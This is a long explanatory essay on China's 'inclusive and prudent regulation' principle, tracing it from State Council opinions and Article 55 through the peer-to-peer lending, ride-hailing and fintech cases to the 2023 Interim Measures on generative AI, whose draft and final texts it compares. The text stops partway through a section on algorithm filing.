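# Inclusive and prudent regulation in China: its origins and its application to generative AI

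## Where did inclusive and prudent regulation come from, and what does it require?

Inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎监管, *baorong shenshen jianguan*) is a principle of Chinese economic governance. Officials who follow it give a new kind of business room to develop, monitor it as it grows, and intervene in proportion to the risks that emerge. Official English translations also use "tolerant" for "inclusive" and "cautious" for "prudent". The State Council, China's cabinet, developed the principle between 2016 and 2019 with ride-hailing, bike sharing and similar app-based services in mind. In July 2023, seven agencies wrote it into the country's first binding rules on generative AI.

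### Services that the licensing rules had not foreseen

Chinese law classifies cars, homes and gas supplies by use, and imposes heavier duties on commercial use. Zhang Xiaoyu (2016), in *互联网分享经济对行政法规制的挑战与应对*, a study of how the sharing economy strained administrative law, describes the conflicts that arose when sharing apps mixed commercial and private use. For example, ride-hailing drivers carried paying passengers in private cars. These had no age limit and, on certain conditions, could go six years without an inspection, whereas the owner of a small car registered for commercial passenger service had to scrap it after ten years.

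A 2004 State Council decision also required three permits for taxi services, one each for the company, the driver and the vehicle. Its drafters could not have foreseen a company that directed millions of cars and drivers without owning the cars or employing the drivers. Other services did not fit existing licensing rules either. Hosts who let rooms to tourists were running hotels without a hotel licence, people who cooked for strangers at home had no health certificate, and commuters who carried parcels for a fee needed a courier permit.

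Zhang points out that the services were "illegal" only in a narrow sense. They mostly broke licensing rules made by individual ministries, while contract, consumer and criminal law still applied to them. Some of the old rules had also lost their purpose. Passengers once needed a sealed taximeter because they could not measure the distance themselves, but ride-hailing apps show the route to both passenger and driver. The transport ministry and its partner agencies dropped a planned meter requirement from their July 2016 ride-hailing rules. Enforcement was also hardly practical, because more than 14 million drivers had signed up with Didi, the largest platform, by the end of 2015.

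Jiang Daxing and Wang Shoujie's *共享经济的法律规制* (2018) found that some local governments explicitly prohibited car and home sharing, some explicitly permitted it, and others stated no position. A Tsinghua University teaching case, *互联网+约租车模式的“合法化”之路*, describes how Shanghai went from treating ride-hailing as "illegal operation" to granting Didi the country's first platform licence on 8 October 2015, when many other cities were waiting or cracking down.

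Courts also faced this problem, as in the eastern city of Jinan, where the passenger transport office fined the driver Chen Chao 20,000 yuan for carrying a passenger booked through an app. The appeal court agreed that Chen had no permit but annulled the penalty. It reasoned that judges weighing the harm of a useful new service should consider public feeling as well as the rules in force. Liu Quan (2022) quotes this reasoning in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, a legal history and critique of the principle.

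### Opinions, regulations and the timing of supervision

The State Council issues administrative regulations, which are binding law ranking below the statutes of the national legislature. It also issues opinions, which are policy guidance. Opinions set a direction for ministries and local governments, which then have to change their own rules and practice.

The other concerns timing. An agency can require approval before a business starts, or it can let the business start and check on it during and after its activity. Chinese documents call the latter interim and ex-post supervision (事中事后监管). In the years before 2016, the State Council had been shifting from approval to supervision across the economy. Its departments had already cancelled or delegated more than a third of their approval items, according to Zhejiang Online's *国务院开出2016年简政放权任务清单* (2016). With fewer approvals required, the government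 had to decide how to supervise businesses once they were operating, and it had no settled method for those that no agency yet understood.

### How the wording developed, 2016 to 2019

The State Council's work plan of 23 May 2016, *Key Focus of the Work of Promoting the Reform of Streamlining Administration* (2016), is mostly about cutting approvals, including more than 50 further items that year. In the part on supervision, which Liu quotes, the State Council asked agencies to "explore prudent supervision". If they could not yet judge a new internet or sharing business, they could monitor and analyse it first and let it develop, but they were to supervise strictly where the potential risk was high. The plan did not yet use the four-character phrase 包容审慎, though Liu sees the idea as already formed.

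According to Liu, the full phrase first appeared in Opinion No. 4, dated 13 January 2017, from the cabinet's secretariat, the State Council's General Office (2017). The opinion is about finding new sources of growth for a slowing economy, and one of its items calls for a "dynamic" system of inclusive and prudent regulation.

Two months later the phrase appeared in the premier's annual policy statement to the legislature. In Xinhua's English text, *Report on the Work of the Government* (2017), the government promises to regulate emerging industries "in a tolerant and prudent way". The same passage lists artificial intelligence among the technologies whose development and commercialisation the government wanted to speed up.

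Premier Li Keqiang gave the best-known illustration of the principle at a State Council meeting on 21 June 2017. The State Council's *Premier Li urges inclusive attitude to further promote sharing economy* (2017) reports his argument that WeChat, the messaging and payment app, could not have succeeded under the old way of regulating. Li favoured holding back because, in the account's words, there was "still much yet to be learned about new business models". The sharing economy was already large by then, with a turnover in 2016 of 3.45 trillion yuan, about 505 billion dollars, and some 600 million people served, according to the same account.

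The meeting approved a guideline on the sharing economy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, published it in July with seven other departments, as CGTN reported in *China issues guidelines on the sharing economy*. The NDRC's *关于促进分享经济发展的指导性意见* (2017) warns agencies against controlling new businesses with old methods and requires them to consult the public before imposing any new entry rule. But its fourth point tells agencies to set strict entry conditions for business models closely tied to people's lives and property, social stability, cultural security or financial risk. The eight departments therefore kept prior approval for a good part of the economy, and agencies can interpret "social stability" and "cultural security" very broadly.

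The emphasis soon moved toward enforcement. In a follow-up notice, the NDRC (2018) cited "new situations and new problems" and told local authorities to hold platforms firmly to their duty to protect users. Platforms were to strengthen identity checks and content control by combining AI with human review, and authorities were to enforce the qualifications companies needed to enter a field. The NDRC still called for caution in creating new entry rules.

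In 2019, the State Council added an observation period (观察期) to this approach. In its opinion on interim and ex-post supervision, which Liu quotes, it said that agencies should guide businesses with clear prospects and set an observation period for those they could not yet judge. During that period, agencies should deal promptly with problems, and neither shut the business down out of hand nor leave it alone. The General Office repeated the idea that year in an opinion on platforms.

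Neither passage sets a length for the period, but some local authorities did. Jilin province's market regulator offered new firms one to two years in 2018, before the national opinions, and Laoshan, a district in eastern China, adopted the same range in 2020. Such local rules typically exclude activities that the law expressly forbids or that endanger public safety, life or health. Liu adds that regulators should not wait for the period to end if they come to understand the risk earlier, or if the business crosses a safety limit.

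### How Opinion No. 4 was meant to work

Opinion No. 4 still contains the most detailed description of the mechanism, spread across several items. The mechanism is easiest to follow in the order a new business would encounter it.

Under inclusive and prudent regulation, a new business can start without a special licence. China controls market entry through a "negative list" of restricted sectors, and companies may enter any sector not on the list on equal terms. The General Office told agencies not to rush to add new technologies, industries or business models to the list. For sharing platforms, it asked agencies to study entry rules cautiously and to strengthen interim and ex-post supervision.

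While the business is young, agencies hold off on detailed rules. The opinion describes a move from regulating each specific matter in detail to "trigger-type" management (触发式管理), with safety valves and red lines set in advance. Under this method, an agency decides beforehand which events would justify stepping in and waits for one of them, rather than writing rules for every part of an activity and checking compliance.

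The General Office did not list the red lines or set thresholds for them. It did name a bottom line in the opinion's basic principles: preventing regional and systemic risk, and protecting consumers' lawful rights. "Regional and systemic risk" is a term from financial policy, where it means failures that spread beyond a single firm. The eight departments later gave a much wider list that covers lives, property, stability, culture and finance.

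A trigger works only if someone notices the event, so the opinion calls for early-warning systems, assessments of a technology's maturity and risks, faster feedback from monitoring, and heavier punitive damages for companies that cause harm. Without these measures, the red lines would have no effect until after the damage was done.

Once an industry reaches a certain size and influence, agencies are to develop rules tailored to it. Early tolerance therefore depends on the industry's stage of growth, and successful companies should expect it to end.

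Sensitive fields get separate treatment. When a product is still in development, lacks mature standards or does not fit the existing system at all, agencies are to study and monitor it during development and work out a suitable way to supervise it. The agencies responsible include the drug, banking and securities regulators and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which later led the work on generative AI. This is the only point in the mechanism at which regulators look closely at a product before it has a market. However, the industry or the company must apply for this treatment, so a developer that sees no advantage in early scrutiny need not ask for it.

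### Article 55

The principle became law with the State Council's *Regulations on Optimizing the Business Environment* (优化营商环境条例, 2019), an administrative regulation in force since 1 January 2020. Article 55 is a single sentence, and each of its clauses does separate work:

- The duty falls on governments and their departments, at every level. Companies get no new obligations from it.
- Guided by the aim of encouraging innovation, those bodies must apply inclusive and prudent regulation to new technologies, industries, business formats and models. The list is open-ended.
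- They must make and apply rules and standards by category, according to the nature and characteristics of what they regulate. The clause does not mention levels of risk.
- They must leave sufficient room for development and at the same time ensure quality and safety. "Ensure" (确保) is a strong verb, and nothing in the wording lets an agency trade safety away for growth.
- They may not simply prohibit the new activity, and they may not leave it unregulated.

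Among the neighbouring articles, Article 39 forbids new licences where interim and ex-post supervision or the market can solve the problem, and also forbids agencies to use filing or registration requirements as disguised licences. Article 51 requires supervision to cover all market activity. Article 54 makes random inspection the normal method in market regulation, except in fields that directly affect public safety or people's lives and health, where agencies must inspect everyone.

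Liu describes this step as a move from policy language to a formal legal concept. In practice, an agency that banned a new service outright was now breaching a duty, whereas before it had only been going against policy. Administrative regulations also outrank ministry rules. Under Article 63, a company that believes a ministry's rule conflicts with the Regulations can ask the State Council in writing to review the rule. After 2019 the phrase spread quickly to provincial legislation, the Five-Year Plan of March 2021 and national rules on online trading.

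Article 55 has limited legal force, though. Statutes override it, so a licence required by the legislature still applies. Article 69 of the Regulations lists the failings for which officials can be held responsible, and the list includes creating disguised licences but not breaching Article 55. Only a catch-all item at the end could apply to an agency that banned a new business too readily or ignored it for too long.

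The article also leaves its central terms undefined. It has no test for when a technology is new or stops being new, and no measure of "sufficient" room. It omits the observation period and the red lines of the earlier opinions. Liu classes inclusive and prudent regulation as an "indeterminate legal concept", whose content officials must decide case by case, and warns that different agencies may treat the same violation quite differently. An official who fears blame for an accident may also find it safer to regulate too hard than to explain later why the agency was so tolerant.

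Liu's remedy is a proportionality test. The regulator sets a reasonable purpose, identifies measures that serve it, chooses the least burdensome for business among those that are equally effective, and checks that the benefits justify the costs. This would make decisions easier to challenge, but it would not help a regulator judge how likely a harm is when nobody knows, which is the situation inclusive and prudent regulation was designed for.

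### Why it does not mean light regulation

The principle requires active supervision, though it is often read as a polite name for light regulation, a reading the WeChat story encourages. At the same June 2017 meeting, Li said that inclusiveness did not mean leaving the market alone and that "effective supervision is more important than ever", according to the State Council's report. Article 55 makes this a legal requirement, so an agency violates it by doing nothing as well as by banning everything. Liu also says plainly that the term does not mean weak supervision.

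This reading has some support. Liu also holds that the principle implies some leniency in enforcement, so agencies need not punish every violation. Local governments have acted on this. In 2021, Shanxi province listed 81 kinds of market offence that could go unpunished. The burden is lighter for young companies and for those that commit minor offences. Liu also judges that regulators of online lending and ride-hailing were at first too inclusive and not prudent enough.

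Under the texts, regulators postpone only detailed rule-making, and only while the risk is unclear or low. Monitoring is supposed to start at once, and the safety limits apply from the first day. The hard part is deciding when to step in. Liu warns that once a technology is established and has many users, the public may resist regulation of even an obvious and widespread harm, and a regulator that acts late may no longer be able to do much.

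## How did the approach work for platforms, and how did it reach AI?

The most costly result of early tolerance in China was peer-to-peer lending, in which websites matched savers with borrowers without a bank in between.

### Peer-to-peer lending, 2007 to 2020

China's first lending platform, PPDai, opened in 2007, and regulators left it and its imitators room to grow. According to Liu, much of the internet finance business needed no licence or even registration. *Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending* (Ding, Kavuri and Milne, 2021) describes the years before 2015 as "effectively a regulatory vacuum". The platforms' total volume had reached 300 billion yuan by 2014 (Huang Li, 2015, *互联网金融期盼告别“成长烦恼”*). In March 2015, the premier's policy statement promised to promote the healthy development of internet finance. In July, the People's Bank of China and nine other agencies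 (2015) called for "moderate" supervision and encouraged new platforms and products.

In the original model of peer-to-peer lending, a platform only passes on information about borrowers, and the lender bears the loss if a borrower defaults. Yangguang Huang (2022), in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China*, traces the market's collapse to the platforms' departure from that model. After 2012, competition for lenders' money drove platforms to promise to repay the principal themselves. To back the promise, they pooled lenders' money in reserve funds, and by 2016 almost every platform worked this way. They had become unregulated banks, many of them without professional risk management or a large enough reserve. They could keep the promise as long as new money came in, but when it slowed, a few defaults could empty the reserve and start a run.

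The harm was already visible by then. Ezubao, a platform that promised returns of 9 to 14.6 percent, collapsed in December 2015 and turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. Fortune (2016) reported that the authorities arrested 21 people on suspicion of defrauding about 900,000 investors of more than 50 billion yuan. In April 2016 the State Council's General Office (2016) ordered a clean-up of internet finance, and new rules for lending platforms followed in August. Lending volume nevertheless rose by more than 60 percent in dollar terms between 2016 and 2017, when it peaked at 2.8 trillion yuan, according to Huang.

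Part of the difficulty was that local governments supervised companies that did business nationwide. In *金融央地关系视角下的 P2P 网络借贷监管*, Guo Feng (2016) found that most platforms had registered in a few provinces but could easily lend anywhere, and that some local governments welcomed them while others were hostile. A province could therefore keep the jobs and taxes from a platform whose losses would fall mostly on savers elsewhere.

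The Star's *Panic roils China's peer-to-peer lenders* (2018) reports that the government introduced a registration process in December 2017, for which officials in Shanghai identified 160 problem areas. The following June, Guo Shuqing, chairman of the banking regulator, warned that any product promising returns of more than 8 percent was likely to be "very dangerous". Investors began to pull out. Oman Observer's *Beijing struggles to defuse P2P lending crisis* cites industry data showing that 243 platforms failed in the weeks after the start of June 2018. It reports that many companies closed rather than meet new standards due at the end of that month. Huang lists 30 platforms that each left more than a billion yuan unpaid. Seven of them collapsed in July 2018 and another thirteen in 2019.

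By mid-November 2020 no lending platforms were left, down from a peak of about 5,000, according to the regulator's statement in Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020). In August 2020, Guo had put the peak at about 6,000, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses*. Tang Ziyi's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021) gives 3,600 as the number actually operating in November 2015. The official figure for the damage has varied less. Investors were owed more than 800 billion yuan, of which the police had recovered a little over 80 billion by February 2021.

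Huang counts 6,292 platform failures, not all of them due to fraud. In 1,219 cases the owners had run off, and regulators investigated another 397 for possible fraud. Most of the rest ran out of cash or investors, or never made a profit. Closing the whole industry also hurt people who had borrowed honestly. In *Consequences of China’s 2018 Online Lending Regulation and the Promise of PolicyTech*, Xin Li used individuals' credit applications to study the switch from what Li calls an "all-in" to an "all-shutdown" policy, and found that it held borrowers back economically.

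Defenders of inclusive and prudent regulation can fairly say that online lending shows the danger of inclusiveness without prudence, because most of the tolerance came before the State Council adopted the phrase and regulators did little of the monitoring that the later documents require. But when the General Office first used the full phrase in January 2017, Ezubao had already failed and the clean-up was under way, yet the industry's biggest year was still to come. Regulators knew of the danger but could not contain it, because millions of people had money in the platforms by then and a sudden closure would itself have caused losses. Pan Gongsheng, a deputy governor of the central bank, said in December 2019 that "we have paid a huge price" (China Banking News, *Central Bank Says China Has Paid “Huge Price” for Online Financial Risk*). In 2022 the regulator reaffirmed that all financial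 business needs a licence, so prior approval prevailed, at least in finance (China Banking News, 2022).

### WeChat, bicycles and ride-hailing

WeChat, Premier Li's example, is usually counted as a success. Critics at first worried about what people would say on the app, the safety of its payments and the small traders who sold through it. Liu credits the government's patience with the growth of a chain of businesses around the app. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials chose it after the fact from among the survivors. It also leaves out what came later. Wang Yongqiang (2024), in *包容审慎监管视角下平台经济竞争失序的法治应对*, argues that platform regulation was "more inclusive and less prudent". In Wang's account, agencies promoted the industries they oversaw and neglected competition law, while large platforms abused their position over the businesses that used them, blocked links to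 rivals and bought potential competitors.

Shared bicycles caused visible problems from the start. Riders left them all over the pavements, and companies held users' deposits and personal data. In August 2017 the transport ministry and nine other departments issued guidance that explicitly called for inclusive and prudent regulation. In Liu's view, the industry then developed in an orderly way and solved the "last kilometre" of urban journeys. That verdict is generous. The service survived, but by the end of 2018 more than ten million users of Ofo, one of the two largest companies, were waiting in an online queue for the return of their deposits.

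Regulators of ride-hailing went from hardly any entry requirements to very strict ones. At first anyone with a driving licence and a car could sign up, and companies competed for the market with subsidies. The July 2016 measures then extended the taxi trade's three permits to ride-hailing. Some cities added conditions on the driver's household registration and education, or on the car's number plate and engine size. Many drivers could not or would not comply, so a large part of the trade, according to Liu, was still operating illegally after the reform that was meant to legalise it.

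Compliance took most of a decade. Zhejiang's transport department (2023) set a target for 2025 that 85 percent of cars and drivers would have the proper permits, so even a rich and well-run province was still some way short of full compliance. Jiemian's *China logs 904 million ride-hailing orders in November* reports 394 licensed platforms nationwide, but only 28 major cities with compliance above 80 percent. In Nanjing, compliance reached 97 percent of orders in December 2025. According to Huanqiu's report on the Nanjing reform (2026), the city's new rules set no household-registration condition for drivers. Nanjing's officials expect easier entry to raise compliance further, which suggests that the earlier rules caused some of the lawbreaking.

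### A ban without an observation period

Regulators were not as patient with initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling digital tokens it has created. In September 2017, eight months after Opinion No. 4, the central bank and six other agencies ordered all such fundraising to stop immediately. By 2019 the central bank had reported that 173 token and virtual-currency platforms had closed without incident, according to Yicai Global's *China Closes Crypto, P2P Platforms in Mass Housecleaning, PBOC Says*.

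Liu argues that a total ban on coin offerings was not necessarily the most suitable measure, although the comparison with the 800 billion yuan of unpaid loans seems to support acting early. Coin offerings were open to fraud and money laundering, but they also gave young blockchain companies quick access to funds, and other governments found ways to separate good offerings from bad ones. German regulators judged each token by its content and business model, the United States treated offerings that met certain conditions as public sales of securities, and Singapore and Australia classified tokens by the rights they gave the holder.

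The two cases are hard to compare because we can't know how the banned industry would have developed. The ban does show that Chinese regulators can move fast when they regard an activity as illegal fundraising and it still has few users. The same ban would be harder to justify today because Article 55 now forbids agencies from simply prohibiting a new business.

### What Chinese lawyers criticise

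Liu supports the principle but argues that its central instruction, to step in at the right time, may be impossible to follow. Some regulators wait until a specific harm is both very likely and serious, while others act when irreversible loss is merely possible. Liu thinks these approaches are hard to reconcile because the first rests on optimism about technology and the second on pessimism. Article 55 does not specify which to follow or define how much room is "sufficient", so almost any date of intervention can be defended beforehand and criticized afterwards. Even a well-timed measure may soon be out of date, and officials tend to use the tools they know, as they did with the taxi permits.

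Discretion also makes enforcement hard to predict, since the principle is that agencies should treat businesses differently according to their type and stage of growth. Local protectionism makes enforcement even less predictable when regions apply different standards to the same platform.

Besides the proportionality test described above, Liu proposes several remedies:

- **Trials.** In a regulatory sandbox, companies test a product under supervision with less fear of penalties. Britain's financial regulator introduced the idea in 2015, the People's Bank of China began pilots in 2019, and five Chinese departments extended it to car safety in February 2022. Because regulators and companies work so closely in a sandbox, Liu wants third parties to evaluate the results.
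- **Open decisions.** Agencies should hold hearings, publish their analysis of a rule's costs and benefits, and let companies and the public challenge it. They should then keep checking whether the rule works.
- **Room for honest mistakes.** Officials who err in good faith should face lighter consequences, which would ease their fear of blame.
- **Review.** Other officials should check new rules for legality and for effects on competition, and courts should examine whether enforcement was reasonable as well as lawful.

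Even trials would not settle when to regulate, because a sandbox reveals only harms that appear on a small scale. The lending platforms' guarantee would probably have passed such a test, since it failed only when money stopped flowing in across the market.

Lu Chao (2024), in *包容审慎监管的行政法理与中国实践*, attributes the difficulty to the structure of Chinese government. Lu describes China as a "developmental state", whose officials put economic growth first, and finds that local governments therefore often struggle to balance inclusiveness and prudence. The approach also needs a mature legal framework and capable administrators. If Lu is right, better guidance on when to intervene would not be enough, because the local officials who apply it have reasons to favour growth. This fits well with Guo Feng's account of lending, in which local supervisors oversaw a business whose losses were national.

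### The tightening of 2020 to 2023

In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, days before trading was due to start. Five weeks later Guo Shuqing told a financial technology conference in Singapore that regulators must take "timely and targeted measures to prevent new systemic risks", as reported in Caixin's *Fintech Giants Could Pose ‘New Systemic Risks,’ Warns Banking Watchdog Chief* (2020). He was referring to companies that had become too big to fail and to the few that dominated small payments. According to Xinhua's *China to embrace new fintech challenges with innovation, prudence* (2020), Guo also accused technology giants of using data monopolies against competitors, and said that China had learned from earlier challenges in financial technology. The campaign soon spread beyond finance. In April 2021 the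 market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform.

Euromoney's *China’s bank regulator takes aim squarely at big fintech* concluded that Beijing had come to distrust and even fear these companies. Guo used milder words, quoted in Crowdfund Insider (2020), promising "a positive and prudent approach" that would encourage innovation while strengthening risk control.

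The change of direction was consistent with the principle, since platforms had reached the size at which Opinion No. 4 called for tailored rules. The government also kept the phrase, adding it to the Five-Year Plan and the online trading rules in the middle of the campaign. Du Liqun (2023), an economist at Peking University, writes that platforms first enjoyed a lenient "inclusive and prudent" environment, until monopoly and the "disorderly expansion of capital" made tighter supervision necessary.

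But stopping the world's largest share sale at the last moment, after regulators had cleared it, is very hard to describe as enforcing a red line set in advance. The tightening therefore looks like the principle's late stage carried out as a campaign, with the severity one would expect from regulators who believed they had waited too long.

By March 2023 the emphasis had changed again. The premier's policy statement that month called for support for the platform economy and better "normalised" supervision, meaning steady rules instead of campaigns. On 12 July 2023 the new premier, Li Qiang, met platform companies and repeated the message. The seven agencies published the Interim Measures on generative AI the next day.

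### From platforms to AI

China had, in effect, already tried the approach on AI with facial recognition. Chinese companies and public bodies adopted the technology early and used it widely. The European Union's data protection regulation gave facial data strict protection from 2018, and San Francisco barred its police and other agencies from using the technology in 2019. China had no specific rules until July 2021, when the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation for civil cases. The Personal Information Protection Law followed in August and classed facial data as sensitive. Liu notes that companies and agencies had already collected much facial data by then, and that people cannot change their faces as they would a password. Liu leaves open whether regulators had been too inclusive.

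Lawmakers meanwhile extended the phrase from business to technology. Guizhou province included it in a 2019 regulation on big data security, and Zhejiang in a 2020 regulation on the digital economy. The national legislature followed with its revision of the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, adopted in December 2021 and in force from January 2022. Under Article 35, the state encourages the use of new technology and, on the inclusive and prudent principle, promotes trials of new technologies, products, services and models. The article does not mention AI, but it raised the principle from a regulation to a statute. It also applied the principle more narrowly, to create opportunities for trials rather than to tell agencies how to regulate, as Article 55 does.

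Two cities then set out how such an approach could apply to AI. Shenzhen's regulation on promoting the AI industry, in force from November 2022, sorts applications by risk. It calls for prior assessment and early warning for high-risk applications. For medium- and low-risk ones, the developer discloses information in advance and the authorities follow up afterwards. Shanghai's regulation, in force a month earlier, puts high-risk products on a list and subjects them to a compliance review. It also provides for sandboxes and allows departments to list minor violations that they will not punish. Both regulations exist mainly to promote an industry, but unlike Article 55, they tie the degree of tolerance to the level of risk.

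A related term, "agile governance" (敏捷治理), entered AI policy separately, from science and technology policy, where Chinese writers often pair it with inclusive and prudent regulation. A national expert committee made it one of eight principles for responsible AI in June 2019, and in March 2022 the central leadership included it in its opinion on the ethics of science and technology. There it means tracking ethical risks, giving early warning, and adjusting rules quickly as a technology changes. Agile governance is thus mainly about how quickly rules are revised, while inclusive and prudent regulation is about how much freedom to allow before the risks are clear, and so tends to involve less intervention at the start. An agency could regulate AI strictly from the first day and still be agile if it kept updating its rules. The 2019 principles also include continuing research into the potential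 risks of more advanced AI, which none of the platform documents had included.

In May 2023, Beijing's city government applied the phrase used for platforms to the most capable AI models, in a set of measures to promote general-purpose AI. The last part, headed "exploring an inclusive and prudent regulatory environment", proposes a pilot in Zhongguancun, the city's technology district. It also requires companies to complete a security assessment before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The city, home to many of the country's leading AI developers, was thus seeking leeway for the industry a month after the CAC had published a much stricter draft for the whole country.

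## What changed between the April 2023 draft and the final rules, and why?

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023). A CAC leadership meeting approved the measures on 23 May. Six other agencies also consented: the NDRC, the broadcasting administration, and the Ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security. The joint order is dated 10 July. The CAC published it on 13 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. The final title added the word "interim" (暂行), a hint to companies that more changes might follow.

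### The two texts side by side

The table follows the Chinese text of the Interim Measures and the draft as Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) reproduced and translated it for Stanford's DigiChina project. A "provider" is anyone who offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Art. 2: services to the public in China, with an express exclusion for development and use that does not serve that public |
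| Accuracy of output | Art. 4(4): content must be true and accurate | Art. 4(5): effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Art. 7(4): provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7(4): effective measures to raise quality and strengthen the same four properties |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Art. 6: before any service to the public | Art. 17: public-opinion services only |
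| Banned output | Art. 15: prevent repetition within three months, by retraining or similar means | Art. 14: promptly stop and remove it, correct the model, report it; no deadline |
| Misconduct by users | Art. 19: suspend or end service for breaches of law, business ethics or social morality | Art. 14: for illegal acts, warn, restrict, suspend or end service; keep records and report |
| Real names | Art. 9: users must give them | No provision |
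| User profiling | Art. 11: banned, unless other law provides otherwise | Art. 11: no ban, but no collection of unnecessary personal information |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Art. 10: protect all users | Art. 10: protect minors |
| Information for regulators | Art. 17: descriptions of data, annotation and algorithms | Art. 19: inspections, with explanations and technical and data support |
| Foreign services | No separate provision | Art. 20: CAC can have them blocked |
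| Penalties where no higher law sets one | Art. 20: warning up to suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: warning up to suspension; no fine |
| Promotion of the industry | Art. 3: support for basic technologies | Arts. 3, 5 and 6: inclusive and prudent regulation, new applications, chips, data and computing power |

The exclusion in Article 2 probably changed the rules less than most commentary assumed. In the DigiChina translation, the draft covers research and development itself, as well as services to the public. The Chinese sentence is narrower, and most naturally covers only those who develop or use generative AI in order to serve the public.

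Companies still had reason to worry, because the draft did not define "the public". Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, recall asking whether a tool licensed to one firm for its own staff would count. The final text makes it fairly clear that it does not. An expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account also supported internal use and supply between businesses. A laboratory can therefore develop a model of any capability outside the Measures until it offers the model to the public. It then becomes a provider, and Article 7 covers its pre-training data as well.

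### From guaranteeing a result to making an effort

No developer could meet the draft's rules on accuracy, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the open web, and nobody can verify every sentence.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on millions of web pages, and one page gives the wrong opening year for a bridge. Under the draft, the company has failed to ensure that its training data are true, however carefully it filtered them. If the chatbot repeats the wrong year, the company has also broken the rule that output must be true and accurate. It then has three months to prevent the mistake from recurring.

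Under the Interim Measures, a regulator would have to look at what the company did. The company might have dropped unreliable sites, compared sources and tested samples of the data. If those measures were effective in general, the company has not breached the rules just because the wrong year remains in the data. The same reasoning applies to the chatbot's answer. Article 14 would not apply, because a mistaken date is not illegal content.

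The outcome is different if the page falsely accuses a named shopkeeper of theft. Article 4(4) forbids infringing other people's reputation, even if the provider tried hard to avoid it. The duty of effort thus covers ordinary inaccuracy, while compliance with the rules on prohibited content and other people's rights still depends on the result.

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) describes the change as a shift to a "more negligence-based standard". That is a fair description of the accuracy rules, except that they require measures to be "effective". After a serious error, a regulator could argue that measures which failed to prevent it were not effective, and companies have no published threshold to cite in reply.

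The three-month deadline had also, in effect, required providers to guarantee that a model would not repeat an answer. Fine-tuning can only make repetition less likely. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* emphasised the financial burden, as Zhang did. But the final rules removed only the deadline. Article 14 still requires providers to correct the problem through retraining or other measures, a requirement that Sun and Zeng leave out of their comparison, and it adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities.

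### Privacy and penalties

The final rules dropped the draft's ban on profiling, so a provider can use what people type to profile them, subject to the Personal Information Protection Law. The law firm Han Kun's comparison, *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* by Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), notes that this leaves companies more room to improve their models with user input.

The draft's real-name rule would have made every user identifiable. The CAC dropped it from the final rules, but Duan and colleagues point out that other internet rules may still require identity checks when a company uses generative AI to provide an online information service. Jia and Wang (2023) were therefore premature when they concluded on the day of publication, in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, that people could now technically use the services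 anonymously. Duan and colleagues suggest that the CAC dropped the clause because chatting differs from publishing, and because a company that supplies a model through a programming interface may be unable to check the end user's name.

Dropping the fine mattered little, because it applied only where no law or administrative regulation already set a penalty, and 100,000 yuan is a trivial sum for Baidu or ByteDance. Under Article 21, regulators still apply the penalties in the national statutes on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or five percent of a company's annual turnover. Police penalties and criminal liability also remain. For a breach of the Measures alone, the strongest sanction is now an order to suspend the service, which could cost a large provider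 far more than the old fine.

### Where the rules stayed strict or grew stricter

Providers and users must uphold "socialist core values". The final list of forbidden content adds harm to national security and interests, damage to the national image, and incitement to undermine social stability. The drafters removed content that "may upset economic order or social order", a phrase that could be read very broadly, and replaced "false information" with "false and harmful information". The political restrictions are therefore at least as broad as before, but harmless errors are less likely to break the rules. Article 9 also makes providers responsible as producers of online information content, a term the CAC defined in its 2019 rules on online content. Those rules were written for people who write and publish, so it is unclear how far they fit a company whose users prompt the output.

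Matt Sheehan's 2023 study of the origins of China's AI rules, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that information control was a central goal of the draft, as it had been of the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The study appeared before the final text, but its finding helps explain why the drafters relaxed requirements that were technically hard to meet but kept control over political content.

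Other additions received less attention. Providers must use foundation models, as well as data, from lawful sources. They must sign service agreements with registered users. If they find a user breaking the law, they must keep records and report it. However, they can now respond with a warning, where the draft required suspension or termination.

Article 19 lets regulators inspect a service and requires the provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give "necessary" technical and data support. Sun and Zeng read this as explicitly requiring providers to hand over the training data and algorithms themselves, but the text does not go that far. An inspector could use the support clause to demand samples or access, but the article does not define "necessary". Inspectors must keep trade secrets and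 personal information confidential.

Article 20 of the final rules lets the CAC act against services based abroad by notifying the relevant bodies, which take technical measures such as blocking. The draft covered any service offered to the public in China but had no such mechanism. Sun and Zeng describe how sellers on the shopping site Taobao offered ChatGPT logins soon after its release, even though OpenAI did not accept registrations from China. According to Duan and colleagues, a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own public product must also comply with the rules, and regulators can punish it directly.

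### Filing as a licence

On paper, generative AI does not need its own licence. Article 17 calls for a security assessment and an algorithm filing (备案), in which the provider gives the CAC details of its algorithm. The draft required both before launch, but Jia and Wang noticed that the final text omits the word "before".

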